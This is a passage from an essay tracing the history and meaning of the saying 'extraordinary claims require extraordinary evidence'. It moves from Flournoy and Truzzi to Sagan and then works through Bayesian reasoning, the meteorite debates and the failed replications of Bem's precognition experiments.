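Even so, Smith's feats did not satisfy Flournoy. In the best case, she was on a tram when she had a vision of a colleague talking to a lady. She heard him say "It is very curious, extraordinary", and then felt a violent jolt. The colleague later confirmed the visit and the words, and added that a loud ring at the door had interrupted the conversation. But the story comes from Smith, and the colleague confirmed it only after she had told him what she had seen. Flournoy called the case "still not irreproachable". He was inclined to believe that she had some telepathic ability, but he never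 found a case that proved it.

Flournoy's best detective work concerned his own family. At their first meeting, Smith had a vision of two dark-haired brides who looked alike, and heard the name "Dandiran". Flournoy's mother and aunt had married on the same day, and the aunt's husband was a M. Dandiran. The vision astonished him, but over time he noticed that all of Smith's revelations about his family had come in his first six sittings, with none in the next five years. They concerned only his mother's side, and only two short periods.

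He enquired and learned that his mother's family had once employed Smith's mother as a dressmaker, and that she had known them in exactly those two periods. One would expect this pattern if Smith was repeating stories from her childhood, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if she could really see into the past.

### How Flournoy's sentence became Laplace's

Flournoy named his second principle after Laplace but made clear that the wording was his own, remarking that it could take many forms and adding "I shall express it thus". The translator's preface leaves this out and puts the sentence in quotation marks after the words "Principle of La Place". Someone who read only the preface could easily take it for a quotation from Laplace.

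The quotations website WIST now attributes to Laplace the sentence "The weight of evidence for an extraordinary claim must be proportioned to its strangeness". It gives the source as "The Principle of Laplace", which is Flournoy's label, not the title of a work by Laplace. RationalWiki also attributes the sentence to Laplace. Wikipedia still does too, and says it comes from his essays of 1810 and 1814. Laplace instead wrote the sentence about strong proofs in those essays.

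Somebody has also changed "the facts" to "an extraordinary claim", which makes the sentence sound more like Sagan. More seriously, all of these versions omit the principle of Hamlet. Flournoy wrote the sentence as half of a rule meant to restrain both dogmatic skeptics and believers, but people now quote only the half that restrains believers.

### Joseph Rinn's "wonderful evidence"

A few years after Flournoy's book, Joseph Rinn, an American businessman, skilled conjuror and lifelong friend of Harry Houdini, used a similar line against mediums. In 1906 he told the *New York Times* that "Wonderful phenomena need wonderful evidence in their support" and are otherwise worthless. In the *Washington Post* in 1911, he attacked scientists who had endorsed mediums, saying that no such evidence existed because no medium had ever produced phenomena "under conditions where fraud has been impossible".

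Rinn's demand concerned the conditions of the test. A conjuror knows that a hundred people in the same dark room can all miss the same trick, so better controls are worth more than extra witnesses. But no test could meet his demand if it is taken literally because, as Flournoy had pointed out, nobody can completely exclude an error they have not thought of.

Believers also used the saying. In a 1911 book in favour of spirit photography, James Coates wrote that "Extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence", and then offered what he considered such evidence. Loxton thinks that Rinn's work influenced the skeptics of the later twentieth century, but leaves open whether their slogan came from Rinn.

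### Flournoy's answers to the five questions

1. **Testimony or all evidence?** All evidence. Flournoy weighed objects, handwriting, experiments and what he had seen for himself, as well as other people's reports.

2. **What makes a claim extraordinary?** Conflict with accepted scientific principles, which is a matter of degree. An object that passes through a wall is stranger than one that moves by itself across a room. But Flournoy thought that judgements of strangeness would differ from person to person until the experts agreed.

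3. **What does he demand?** Evidence in proportion to the strangeness. It does not have to be of any special kind, and he allowed several weak pieces of evidence for telepathy to add up, provided that they did not share a common source of error.

4. **Can anyone meet the demand?** Yes. Flournoy thought that the evidence for objects moving without contact had met it, perhaps wrongly. He also held that no probability ever reaches zero or certainty, so any verdict can change.

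5. **Belief or action?** The principle of Laplace governs belief. The principle of Hamlet also affects what people bother to investigate, since someone who was sure that objects cannot move by themselves would never have gone to see Palladino. Neither principle says what to do about a danger that remains unproved.

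## What did Truzzi and Sagan mean by it?

Marcello Truzzi put the saying into its modern form at the end of 1975, in the letters column of *Parapsychology Review*. He taught sociology at Eastern Michigan University, came from a circus family and had a lifelong interest in conjuring. His letter, which Loxton quotes, contrasts a report of a handshake with a report of two men floating in the air. Truzzi admits that the witness to the handshake might be lying and the other witness telling the truth. But he says science will accept the handshake on less evidence, because the floating men would require "a radical reconstruction of our view of nature".

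Hume would have rejected the floating men because people have always seen unsupported bodies fall. Truzzi's reason is that too much of science would have to change if they were real. The two reasons usually lead to the same conclusion, but a claim can be very improbable without contradicting any theory. For example, a secret handshake between the leaders of two countries at war would astonish everyone but require no change to physics.

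A year later Truzzi used the same reason to define extraordinary claims. In an editorial for the first issue of *The Zetetic*, the journal of the new skeptics' committee, he called claims extraordinary if they were "revolutionary in their implications for established scientific generalizations already accumulated and verified". Under this definition, a claim is not extraordinary just because it contradicts common opinion or an untested theory. He also linked the rule to Hume's essay on miracles.

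### Events and their explanations

In "On the Extraordinary" (1978), Truzzi distinguishes the event someone reports from their explanation of it. Either can be ordinary or extraordinary, so there are four combinations.

| | Ordinary explanation | Extraordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary event** | Routine science | A crop fails, and people blame the gods |
| **Extraordinary event** | A "mind-reading" horse picks up unconscious signals from people | A little green man steps out of a saucer, and people conclude that aliens have come to study us |

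Truzzi recommends that investigators first check whether anything unusual happened. If the event was ordinary, they should never give it an extraordinary explanation when a simpler one will do. If it was unusual, they should still look for an ordinary explanation first, and turn to extraordinary ones only if the ordinary ones prove inadequate.

Ruling out the ordinary explanations does not establish any particular extraordinary one. Suppose an experiment convinced every reasonable person that its subjects guessed better than chance and that no ordinary explanation could account for it. The cause could be telepathy, but it could also be psychokinesis (the power to affect objects by thought) or even demonic possession. Similarly, the claim that a spacecraft from another planet landed in a field includes two claims, that something landed and that it came from another planet. Marks in the grass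 might be good evidence for the first but almost no evidence for the second.

### Which claims are the most extraordinary?

Truzzi thought many scientists ranked strange claims in the wrong order because they confused what surprised them with what their theories ruled out. Finding Bigfoot, a large unknown ape, would only add a species to zoology, even though Bigfoot sounds sillier than telepathy. Telepathy would force psychologists and physiologists to rethink a good deal. Seeing the future would be even more revolutionary, since it might change basic ideas about space and time. By Truzzi's rule, seeing the future needs the most evidence of the three and Bigfoot needs the least.

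Truzzi also complained of guilt by association. The French psychologist Michel Gauquelin had reported statistical correlations that seemed to support parts of astrology, without proposing any cause for them. One prominent critic told Truzzi that he found these correlations less likely than the claims of parapsychology. Truzzi was amazed, because an unexplained correlation would not directly threaten any important theory in astronomy or biology, and he suspected that the critic was really reacting to horoscopes.

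Truzzi's ranking is useful, but it measures only one reason for doubt, a claim's conflict with theory. Decades of searching for Bigfoot without producing a body make the ape less likely to exist, though its discovery would be no more revolutionary than before. In the odds formula, a conflict with theory lowers a claim's prior probability, and so do other things, such as a long record of failed searches.

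### The possibility of fraud

Truzzi wanted people to judge the event, the witness and the report separately. An event may be extraordinary, a witness credible and a report plausible, and none of these judgments determines the others. He objected to critics such as C. E. M. Hansel, who seemed to him to presume that an experimenter had cheated whenever cheating was the only ordinary explanation left. He argued that such a charge had no place in science because nobody could test it.

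Truzzi went too far in the other direction when he wrote that people should "at least tentatively accept" an extraordinary event if the witness is credible and the report plausible. If an event has prior odds of 1 to 1,000, a report from a witness who gives one false report in 100 raises its probability to only about 9 per cent. A few pages later, Truzzi concluded more cautiously that a single such report may not be enough for a final judgement, and that people should remain skeptical, though less so than before they heard it.

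In the first issue of Truzzi's new journal, Zetetic Scholar, his essay followed a paper by Laurent Beauregard, who used some algebra to address the problem of fraud. Beauregard starts from an argument that C. D. Broad had formulated and rejected. When a normally honest, careful scientist cheats or blunders, the behavior is abnormal but breaks no law of nature, so it might seem that suspecting the scientist is always more reasonable than accepting a paranormal result, however good the evidence. Beauregard thought this could not be right, because it would also rule out any discovery that overturned established science.

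He replaced it with a formula. Let A be the probability of the paranormal claim before the evidence, and L the probability that the evidence would turn up if the claim were false. Assume that the evidence would certainly turn up if the claim were true. Then the probability of the claim after the evidence is

P = A / [A + (1 − A) × L]

This is Bayes's theorem again, with a likelihood ratio of 1/L. Beauregard imagines a generous skeptic who sets L at one half. If A is one in a million, P rises only to about two in a million. A believer might use the same formula but disagree about both inputs, setting A at one half, on the grounds that existing science is neutral on the question, and L at one in 100 for the best cases. P is then 99 per cent.

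Beauregard added that the evidence cannot make the believer less confident. If fraud or error was certain to produce the evidence anyway, L is 1 and P stays at one half. But this follows from his assumption that the evidence is always something the claim predicts. A careful experiment that looked for telepathy and found nothing would lower the believer's P below one half.

His formula also suggests a way to settle the quarrel between Hansel and Truzzi. If one experimenter in 1,000 would fake a positive result, no single experimenter's positive result can multiply the odds of the claim by more than 1,000. Truzzi was right that the possibility of cheating does not show that a particular person cheated, but a critic can call the claim unproved without showing that anyone did. Beauregard thought the history of fraud in psychical research gave a fairly objective basis for estimating L.

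### The break with the skeptics' committee

By the time these papers appeared, Truzzi had left CSICOP, the committee he had helped to found. It grew out of a statement against astrology that 186 scientists and philosophers signed in 1975. The philosopher Paul Kurtz led it, and Truzzi edited its journal. According to Psi Encyclopedia's *Marcello Truzzi*, he edited two issues and resigned on 29 October 1977. He had wanted a scholarly journal in which believers and skeptics could argue with each other, while his colleagues wanted a popular one.

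Rensberger (1978) reported the split in the *New York Times* article *Skeptics Criticized on Paranormal Issue*. Truzzi told him, "I don't doubt that 99 percent of occultism is empirically false", but said that the committee was "tarring everybody with the same brush" and might be dismissing the beginnings of a science. Kurtz replied that the committee did want fair investigations and that the main disagreement was about how much effort should go into reaching the public. Truzzi wanted to build a body of evidence against a claim before denouncing it publicly, whereas Kurtz thought that when a paranormal claim got wide attention, the skeptical position should get some too.

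Kurtz and Truzzi also disagreed about how dangerous irrational beliefs were. Kurtz saw irrationality growing, with grave consequences for a society that public opinion heavily influences. Truzzi called this "absolute nonsense". He thought believers were giving up supernatural explanations and submitting their ideas to scientific tests, which he considered healthy. Waiting for the evidence would do harm if Kurtz was right, but very little if Truzzi was. Two people could therefore agree on how much evidence telepathy needed and still disagree about when to speak out against it.

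In the editorial that opened *Zetetic Scholar*, Truzzi compared the committee to a lawyer for scientific orthodoxy. He thought science needed lawyers on both sides, but that no group of advocates should act as the gatekeepers of knowledge. His journal would be a "friend of the court", which supplies information to help the court decide. He still placed the burden of proof on the claimant.

### Pseudo-skepticism

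Truzzi's complaint about his former colleagues became an argument about what "skeptic" means. In his 1987 essay on pseudo-skepticism, he said that skepticism means doubt rather than denial. He argued that someone who declares a claim false but still uses the name "skeptic" gains a false advantage, because people treat the denial as doubt, which needs no support. Truzzi called such critics pseudo-skeptics, because he held that a denial needs evidence too.

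The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci accepts part of this in *Do extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence?* His example is a set of strange lights that a Mexican military aircraft recorded near Campeche in March 2004. Experts promptly attributed them to meteor fragments, electrical flares in the atmosphere, sparks of plasma or weather balloons. These explanations were also claims, which the experts had not supported, and all of them were wrong. Robert Sheaffer, an investigator from the skeptics' committee, later traced the lights to gas flares at a group of oil wells.

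But Pigliucci rejects the idea that a proper skeptic must be agnostic about everything unproved. He agrees that agnosticism is the only sensible view on whether the number of stars visible from Rome on a given night is odd or even, but he thinks it would be foolish about quantum mechanics, which an enormous amount of evidence supports. He compares Truzzi to the Pyrrhonists, ancient skeptics who suspended judgement because they thought every argument had an equally good counter-argument. Pigliucci prefers the Academic skeptics, such as Cicero, who held that some views are more persuasive than others. On his view, people may judge the next report of telepathy very probably false without investigating it.

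The Campeche case shows how both men can be right. Suppose a critic put the chance of a spacecraft at one in a million and thought the four proposed explanations about equally likely. The critic could be almost certain that the lights were not a spacecraft, but anyone who picked one of the four explanations would have at most one chance in four of being right. The right answer was not among them. Hume had praised Cardinal de Retz for similar restraint over the regrown leg.

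A person who says a claim is very probably false still needs a reason. For telepathy, existing knowledge of physics and physiology, together with the failure of past experiments, may be reason enough. In a field where people know little, there may be no such reasons, and a confident denial is then as unsupported as a confident assertion. Truzzi's rule is therefore easy to satisfy for some denials and hard for others.

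Truzzi was not entirely neutral himself. In 2001 the skeptic Michael Shermer called him a fence-sitter and asked whether he believed in psychic powers. Truzzi said he "strongly" disbelieved in them personally, but his scientific view was that parapsychology had not met its burden of proof. So he could disbelieve a claim and still object when someone declared it false in the name of science.

### Did Truzzi give up the saying?

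Some writers sympathetic to parapsychology report that Truzzi came to regard the saying as flawed because nobody can measure objectively how extraordinary a claim is. He did become uneasy about it. According to the Psi Encyclopedia, he warned in a 1998 essay that people could misuse the saying, and he named the definition of "extraordinary" as a central problem. Mullins quotes a passage in which Truzzi says Sagan had popularised it into "almost the war cry of some scoffers".

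But Truzzi did not reject the rule. Even in his 1987 attack on pseudo-skeptics, he held that more extraordinary claims carry a heavier burden of proof. In a 2000 introduction to the study of scientific anomalies, he wrote that the field "expects evidence of a claim to be commensurate with its degree of extraordinariness". He also kept his old standard of comparison, describing anomalies in *The Perspective of Anomalistics* as alleged extraordinary events that currently accepted scientific theory does not explain.

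Truzzi later became less confident. In 1978 he had thought it "far easier" to measure a claim against scientific theory than against what most people expect. He had also hoped that both sides would agree on how much evidence each claim needed, but twenty years later they still had not.

### Where Sagan's version came from

The first known use of Sagan's sentence was in the *Washington Post* in December 1977, two years after Truzzi's letter. Loxton dates Sagan's use before Truzzi's because he mistakenly places *Broca's Brain* in 1974. The book came out in 1979, and the relevant passage discusses a debate inside the skeptics' committee, which did not exist until 1976.

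Truzzi believed that he had made the phrase from remarks by Hume and Laplace, and that Sagan had popularised it. Mullins points out that both men had links with Cornell University and the skeptics' movement, and he suspects that one of them heard it from the other. Judging by the dates, Sagan more likely heard it from Truzzi than the reverse, though either could have used it in conversation for years before it appeared in print. Brownlee and Zollars had already used much the same words in the nineteenth century.

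### The passage in *Broca's Brain*

In the book, Sagan describes a disagreement within the committee. Some members wanted to combat every doctrine that seemed pseudoscientific, while others wanted to judge each issue on its merits, with the burden of proof "squarely on those who make the proposals". Sagan put himself "very much in the latter camp". A version of the passage that circulates online mistakenly places this debate in the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator. Sagan goes on, "I believe that the extraordinary should certainly be pursued", and then adds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

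People usually quote the last sentence alone, much as they quote Flournoy's principle of Laplace without his principle of Hamlet. In context, it is the second half of a piece of advice to scientists, and the first half is to look into strange claims. Sagan sometimes followed this advice against the wishes of other skeptics. He had declined to sign the 1975 statement against astrology because he found its tone authoritarian, although he thought astrology worthless. In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1996), he wrote that three claims about extrasensory perception and related phenomena deserved serious study, including reports of young children who describe a previous life, though he did not expect any of the three to turn out true.

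The passage makes it hard to place Sagan opposite Truzzi. Pigliucci writes that Truzzi understood the saying very differently from Kurtz and Sagan, and that this led to the split. But Truzzi had also written that people should examine an empirical claim "on its own merits", whoever else believes it. The quarrel Rensberger reported was about publicity and the journal, not how much evidence a claim needs. Sagan did stay with the committee, which gave him an award in 1987, and the behaviour of other skeptics troubled him much less than it troubled Truzzi.

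### Visitors from space

Sagan made the saying famous on 14 December 1980, in an episode of his television series *Cosmos* about whether beings from other planets had visited Earth. He thought other civilisations might well exist, and said he would be delighted if they had come here. But before accepting that they had, he wanted hard evidence that had survived skeptical examination, not just a plausible claim or reports from one or two witnesses.

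The claim was extraordinary in a different way from Truzzi's floating men. A visit from another planet need not break any law of nature, and Sagan said it was not impossible. He seems to have thought the claim extraordinary because a visit would be such an important discovery, and because so many earlier reports had come to nothing. Truzzi's 1976 test might not cover the claim, since a visit would contradict few established generalisations.

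Sagan returned to the subject in 1994, when he spoke to the *New York Times Magazine* about John Mack, a Harvard psychiatrist who studied people who said aliens had abducted them. In the remark, which Loxton quotes, Sagan said he had told Mack that "on issues of this importance, extraordinary claims demand extraordinary evidence". Sagan said Mack "would have none of that" because he was content with individual stories and his own judgement that such distressed people must be telling the truth.

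Distress can show that someone is sincere, but a sincere person can still be mistaken. Suppose that out of every million people who were never abducted by aliens, 90 would report an abduction as a hoax and ten would report one because they really believed it. If everyone who was abducted would report it, a report multiplies the odds of an abduction by 10,000. A psychiatrist who could recognise every hoaxer would raise that figure to 100,000. Finding that the remaining people were even more upset would not raise it further, because they would be just as upset whether they remembered a real event or a vivid dream.

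This is a good reason to ask for something other than more testimony. A piece of metal that nobody on Earth could have made would not depend on anyone's memory, and it could have a far higher likelihood ratio than any number of similar stories. It would be "extraordinary evidence" in the sense that it would be very hard to explain without a visit. Sagan did not put it that way, and he never said in general what makes evidence extraordinary.

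Sagan also appeals to the importance of the claim with the phrase "on issues of this importance." A claim's importance does not make it less probable, but it might justify a higher standard of evidence, because a mistake about contact with aliens would embarrass science and mislead many people. Importance can also be a reason to act on weaker evidence, if ignoring a true claim would be worse than believing a false one. Sagan does not explain in this remark how to choose between the two.

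### "Proof" and "evidence"

Truzzi's "proof" and Sagan's "evidence" differ less in meaning than they seem to. Truzzi wrote in 1978 that evidence must be "proportional" to how extraordinary a claim is, and he used the two words almost interchangeably. Sagan's word is still better, because "proof" can suggest that a claim has no support until somebody has proved it.

Both men put the burden of proof on the claimant, but Sagan's sentence lacks anything like Truzzi's rule about denials. Scoffers preferred Sagan's version on its own, probably because it states what believers must do and leaves out both Truzzi's warning to skeptics and Sagan's own advice to pursue the extraordinary.

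Neither man said how much evidence is enough. Truzzi wanted evidence in proportion to the claim but gave no scale for measuring either, and Sagan did not define "extraordinary". Each could recognise a case that fell far short, such as an anecdote about an abduction. Neither said in advance what result would make him believe in telepathy, although Truzzi had complained in 1978 that critics told parapsychologists too little about what would persuade them.

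| Question | Truzzi | Sagan |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about testimony, or about all evidence? | All evidence. The 1975 example has witnesses in it, but the later essays deal mostly with experiments and statistics. | All evidence. He distrusted testimony on its own and asked for physical evidence. |
| What makes a claim extraordinary? | Conflict with what established scientific theory leads people to expect, as a matter of degree. | He never defined it. His examples include claims that break no law of nature. |
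| What does it demand? | Evidence in proportion to the claim, in both amount and quality. | Hard evidence that survives skeptical examination. |
| Can anyone meet the demand? | Yes in principle. He criticised skeptics whom nothing could convince, but thought parapsychology had not met it. | Yes in principle, since he thought some strange claims worth testing. |
| Does it govern belief, or action? | Belief, and to some extent research. Scientists may give a weak report low priority, but may not dismiss it as false. | Belief, together with the advice to investigate. It has no rule for precautions, though in the 1980s he urged governments to act on forecasts of a nuclear winter. |

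## What makes a claim extraordinary, and what makes evidence extraordinary?

People who quote the saying use "extraordinary" in at least six senses. Each example in the table fits one sense but fails at least one other.

| Sense | Example | What the example lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary to massive experience | A piece of lead hovers in the air | Conflict with theory, since physics predicts that very cold lead can hover above a magnet |
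| Improbable beforehand | A shuffled pack of cards comes out in one particular order, a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷ | Strangeness, since every shuffle produces an order as improbable as this |
| Unprecedented | A sprinter beats the world record by a hundredth of a second | Great improbability, since runners break records fairly often |
| Contrary to accepted theory | Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory allows | Conflict with everyday experience, which has nothing to say about Mercury |
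| Strange to the hearer | Honeybees can add one and subtract one | Strangeness to some specialists |
| Important if true | Bacteria have got into a town's drinking water | Conflict with experience or theory |

*Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?* (Shiffrin, Matzke and colleagues, 2021) is a debate between nine researchers that discusses an experiment on honeybees. Experimenters had trained the bees to look at a pattern of shapes and then choose one with one more shape if the shapes were yellow, or one fewer if they were blue. The bees could still do this when the first pattern had a number of shapes that they had not seen in training. Richard Shiffrin, who is not an expert on animal cognition, was skeptical, but Marco Zorzi was not surprised, because his own work had shown that basic number skills can emerge in very simple neural networks.

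Only improbability enters the odds formula. Conflict with experience or theory matters because it is a reason to think a claim improbable. A lack of precedent is also such a reason, though less often. A claim's importance is not a reason to think it improbable. Even a very improbable claim does not always need unusual evidence, as Laplace showed with his numbered tickets.

How strange a claim seems depends on how much the hearer knows. The neurologist Steven Novella (2007), a scientific skeptic, therefore calls a claim extraordinary when it contradicts a large body of established evidence, not just because it is unfamiliar. Novella has had waking dreams in which he sensed an alien presence, lay paralysed and floated across a room. He does not think this makes alien abductions any more likely, because neurology explains such experiences.

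Well-informed people can also judge the same claim differently at different times. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing called the statistical evidence for telepathy overwhelming. The statistician Andrew Gelman rejects that verdict in *I disagree with Alan Turing and Daniel Kahneman* (2014), but thinks telepathy was easier to take seriously in 1950, because quantum physics was still fairly new and more surprises seemed likely. By 2014, he writes, physics had gone through decades of "merely incremental improvements".

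### Strong, plentiful, careful and strange evidence

People call evidence extraordinary when it is strong, plentiful, unusually high in quality, or strange in itself. Only strength, which the likelihood ratio measures, bears on belief. Evidence can have any of the other three properties and still be weak. A thousand people may repeat a rumour they all heard from the same person. A perfectly sharp photograph of a light in the night sky may show exactly what a distant aeroplane would look like.

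Evidence can be suspect because it is so unusual. A 2016 post on the blog Crystal Prison Zone gives the hypothetical example of a researcher who reports that star signs predict personality, with correlations of about 0.7 on every trait. Chance would almost never produce such results, but effects that large are rare anywhere in personality research, so the results are themselves a surprising claim that needs support. As in telepathy experiments, the possibility of fraud or a spreadsheet error limits how far the results can raise the odds of the astrological claim.

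The blog recommends that researchers publish their raw data and processing code, and ideally upload the data automatically, with timestamps, as they collect it. This strengthens the evidence without adding participants, because it leaves fewer ways to get the results if the claim is false.

Weak pieces of evidence can also add up to a strong case. One observation that is four times as probable if a surprising claim is true as if it is false would not be enough to accept the claim. But ten such observations, with independent sources of error, multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million. Geologists came to accept that continents move after combining evidence from the shapes of coastlines, fossils, rock formations and magnetic readings from the sea floor. "Extraordinary evidence" therefore need only mean evidence strong enough, in total, to overcome the claim's improbability.

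### Deming's narrower rule

Deming thinks that the saying has a proper use but that scientists who leave "extraordinary" undefined can apply it to anything the majority dislikes. One of his examples is the 2007 hypothesis that a comet or asteroid hit North America about 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cold period. Geologists had found iridium, tiny spheres of glass and carbon, and traces of widespread fires in sediments of that age. Two critics called the hypothesis an "extraordinary claim" and warned that "spectacular stories" would use up scientists' credibility. Many specialists do reject the impact, but their specific objections to the dating and the supposed traces don't depend on the saying.

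Deming bases his definition on his reading of Hume. He calls a claim extraordinary only if a huge number of observations show the exact opposite, and he defines extraordinary evidence as a larger number of observations in the claim's favour. If people have watched lead fall a million times, they need a million and one observations of hovering lead to believe in it. By this test, the claim that a heavier-than-air machine could fly was never extraordinary, because the stones people had seen fall had no engines or wings. Cold fusion, the supposed production of nuclear energy at around room temperature, was not an extraordinary claim either, unless many people had already tried the identical experiment and failed. If even one condition is new, Deming writes, the evidence is "one-to-zero in favor".

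Deming is right that extraordinary evidence need not be a special kind of evidence, and that novelty alone is a poor objection. But Hume also used "extraordinary" for events that are only unusual, like the ice the Indian prince had never seen, and in a sentence Deming quotes, he wanted stronger testimony for those too. Hume did not require a million and one sightings either. A few witnesses could satisfy his maxim if their being wrong would be more miraculous than the event they reported.

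Counting observations is also a poor way to measure the strength of evidence. One careful demonstration of very cold lead hovering above a magnet should convince a physicist, however often people have seen warm lead fall. And since every new experiment differs from earlier ones in some way, almost any claim could fall outside Deming's definition. Before anyone announced cold fusion in 1989, physicists knew from other experiments how strongly atomic nuclei repel each other. That was weaker evidence against cold fusion than a thousand failures of the identical experiment would have been, but it was a good reason for doubt.

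### Protecting orthodoxy and publishing errors

More broadly, Deming worries that skeptics use the saying to protect orthodoxy, defending mainstream ideas that may be no more reliable than the new ones. He cites a large project that repeated published psychology experiments and found that only 47 per cent of the original effects fell within the range the new results supported. The psychologist Etzel Cardeña argues that many discoveries that transformed a science looked extraordinary at first, and might not have won acceptance if scientists had insisted on extraordinary evidence.

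History is a biased sample, though, because people remember the strange ideas that turned out to be true. Novella points out that while scientists were discovering atoms and electromagnetism, they were also discarding many ideas that proved false.

In the honeybee debate, the mathematical psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers warned of the opposite danger. He expected many extraordinary claims to prove false, and said that publishing them regularly "pollutes the literature". He pointed to attempts to repeat 31 studies from a leading social psychology journal. Thirty of the original studies had found statistically significant effects (results that chance alone would seldom produce), but only six of the repeats did. He added that a published claim is almost impossible to dislodge, as with the discredited study linking vaccination to autism.

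Shiffrin replied that scientists ignore most unlikely results and test the few that seem important, and that he would put up with many false leads for a few discoveries. He interprets the saying as a rule about what scientists should finally accept, not about what journals should print. This removes much of the conflict, since a journal can publish weak evidence for telepathy without anyone having to believe in it. But readers tend to trust what journals print, so Wagenmakers suggested a separate section for speculative claims. Zorzi asked how editors would decide which claims belonged there.

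Another participant, Joachim Vandekerckhove, saw a problem with choosing papers by their results at all. If journals print surprising claims only when the evidence looks strong, readers see only the lucky experiments and cannot tell how strong the evidence really is. He wanted researchers to register their experiments publicly before collecting data.

### Stones from the sky

By the time Jefferson wrote his cautious letter about the Weston meteorite in 1808, most European scientists accepted that stones fall from the sky, but they had taken decades to do so. In 1768, farm workers near Lucé in France heard a noise like thunder and saw a stone come down. Three members of the French Academy of Sciences, including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier, studied it and concluded in 1772 that it was an earthly stone struck by lightning.

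The claim that stones fall from the sky conflicted with theory more than with experience. People had reported them for centuries, but many astronomers thought the space between the planets was empty, and scholars gave little weight to the word of country people. In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni compared old reports, found that they agreed surprisingly well, and argued that the stones came from space. In 1802 the English chemist Edward Howard analysed stones that had fallen in England, Italy, Bohemia and India. They resembled each other closely, and the metal in them contained nickel.

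On 26 April 1803, two or three thousand stones fell around L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went to investigate for the French government's scientific institute. He found no sign that anyone had seen such stones in the area before, and the local mines and foundries produced nothing like them. Witnesses from different villages and occupations gave him matching accounts. The stones lay within an ellipse about ten kilometres long, with the largest towards one end.

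Interviews, chemical tests and a map are all ordinary evidence, but together they were strong because they were unlikely to be wrong for the same reason. Exaggeration by villagers could not explain the nickel in the stones, and a hoaxer who might have planted a few stones could hardly have planted thousands, sorted by size. Most of the remaining doubters were persuaded, although nobody yet knew where the stones came from. Laplace thought that volcanoes on the Moon might have thrown them out.

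The case gives some support to both sides of the argument about orthodoxy. In 1772 it was reasonable to doubt a claim supported by one stone and a few witnesses. But Lavoisier and his colleagues had no good evidence for their own explanation, and scholars undervalued reports that were mostly accurate because they distrusted country people.

### Bem's experiments on seeing the future

In 2011 Daryl Bem, a social psychologist at Cornell University, published nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants. They seemed to show that future events can influence what people do now. In *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011), he quotes the saying and agrees that the lack of any theory to explain such an effect justifies demanding "extraordinary" evidence, but he says it does not justify refusing to consider the evidence.

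In the first of Bem's nine experiments, 100 students looked at two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after each guess. When the picture was erotic, the students were right 53.1 per cent of the time (828 of 1,560 guesses, 48 more than expected by chance). With other pictures they were right 49.8 per cent of the time. Bem calculated that chance would produce a result at least as good as the one for erotic pictures about once in 100 experiments. Eight of the nine experiments gave statistically significant results, and the corresponding probability for all nine combined was about one in 75 billion.

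A figure of one in 100 measures how rarely chance would produce a result this good. It does not imply a likelihood ratio of 100, because it does not measure how much better precognition (knowledge of the future) would predict the result. The success rate that best fits the students' results is 53.1 per cent per guess. That rate makes 828 correct guesses only about 19 times as probable as chance does, and no other fixed rate could give a higher ratio.

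Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, objected that Bem had partly explored his data for patterns, which makes impressive results easier to find. They reanalysed ten of his tests to compare how probable the results were with and without precognition. One test favoured precognition, three favoured chance, and six were inconclusive. Bem, Utts and Johnson (2011), in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, replied that this verdict depended on how large an effect the critics assumed precognition would have, because allowing for large effects that nobody expected would make small effects look more like chance.

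Two other psychologists, Jeffrey Rouder and Richard Morey, estimated that the experiments should multiply anyone's odds by 40, as Medical Xpress (2011) reports. A person who began at even odds would now be 40 to 1 in favour, while a skeptic who began at a million to one against would still be 25,000 to 1 against. Rouder and Morey sided with the skeptic, because precognition has no plausible mechanism and seems to contradict well-supported theories in physics and biology.

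*Feeling the future* (Bem, Tressoldi and colleagues, 2016) combined 90 experiments from 33 laboratories and reported a ratio of about five billion in favour of an effect. Taken at face value, this would move the skeptic from a million to one against to about 5,000 to 1 in favour. In the Center for Open Science's *Bem is Back* (2014), a skeptic reviewing an earlier version wrote that colleagues had asked whether such overwhelming statistics had changed his opinion, and he called the question legitimate.

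However, the five billion figure compares precognition only with chance. Experimenters can also get positive results by trying several analyses, stopping when the numbers look good, or leaving failures unpublished. If these practices had even one chance in 100 of producing such a collection of results without precognition, the ratio could not exceed 100. Bem and colleagues ran eight statistical tests for signs of such problems. Seven found none, but these tests cannot catch everything. Bem later said in an interview about his past experiments, "I used data as a point of persuasion". Replication Index (2018) quotes the interview in calling for the 2011 paper's retraction.

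New experiments were a better test. In *Failing the Future*, Ritchie, Wiseman and French (2012) reported three registered attempts to repeat one of Bem's memory experiments, which found no effect among 150 participants. FORRT's database entry *Feeling the future* lists eight papers that tried to replicate Bem's work, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. In one of the failures, the data favoured chance by 16.6 to 1 on Wagenmakers's assumptions and by 6.2 to 1 on those of Bem, Utts and Johnson, so their dispute about the size of the effect no longer changed which hypothesis the data favoured.

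In *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) had 15 believers in Bem's interpretation and 14 opponents agree on a design for repeating his Experiment 1. Ten laboratories sent their data straight to a public website, much as Crystal Prison Zone had recommended. In 37,836 trials with erotic pictures, participants guessed correctly 49.89 per cent of the time. Bem's original success rate would have produced about 1,200 more correct guesses. The study could still have missed an effect of a few tenths of a percentage point.

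The latest replication shows how even a careful result can mislead. In *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*, Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) first found no precognition, but noticed that people had guessed slightly worse than chance. They registered this as a new prediction and confirmed it in 127,000 trials, with a success rate of 49.65 per cent. Chance would produce a deviation at least that large only 13 times in 1,000, but the likelihood ratio in favour of a real effect could be no higher than about 22. The effect disappeared in a third study of 217,800 trials.

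Bem's claim failed because the evidence was weaker than it looked, and the claim's improbability was a useful warning. *Replications in Comparative Cognition* treats the implausibility of precognition as the clearest sign that the results would not replicate. But Bem had used methods that were common in psychology, and ordinary claims based on similar evidence had attracted much less suspicion. In the honeybee debate, Dora Matzke said that it took Bem's paper to set off a large re-examination, which led psychologists to reject claims already in their textbooks.

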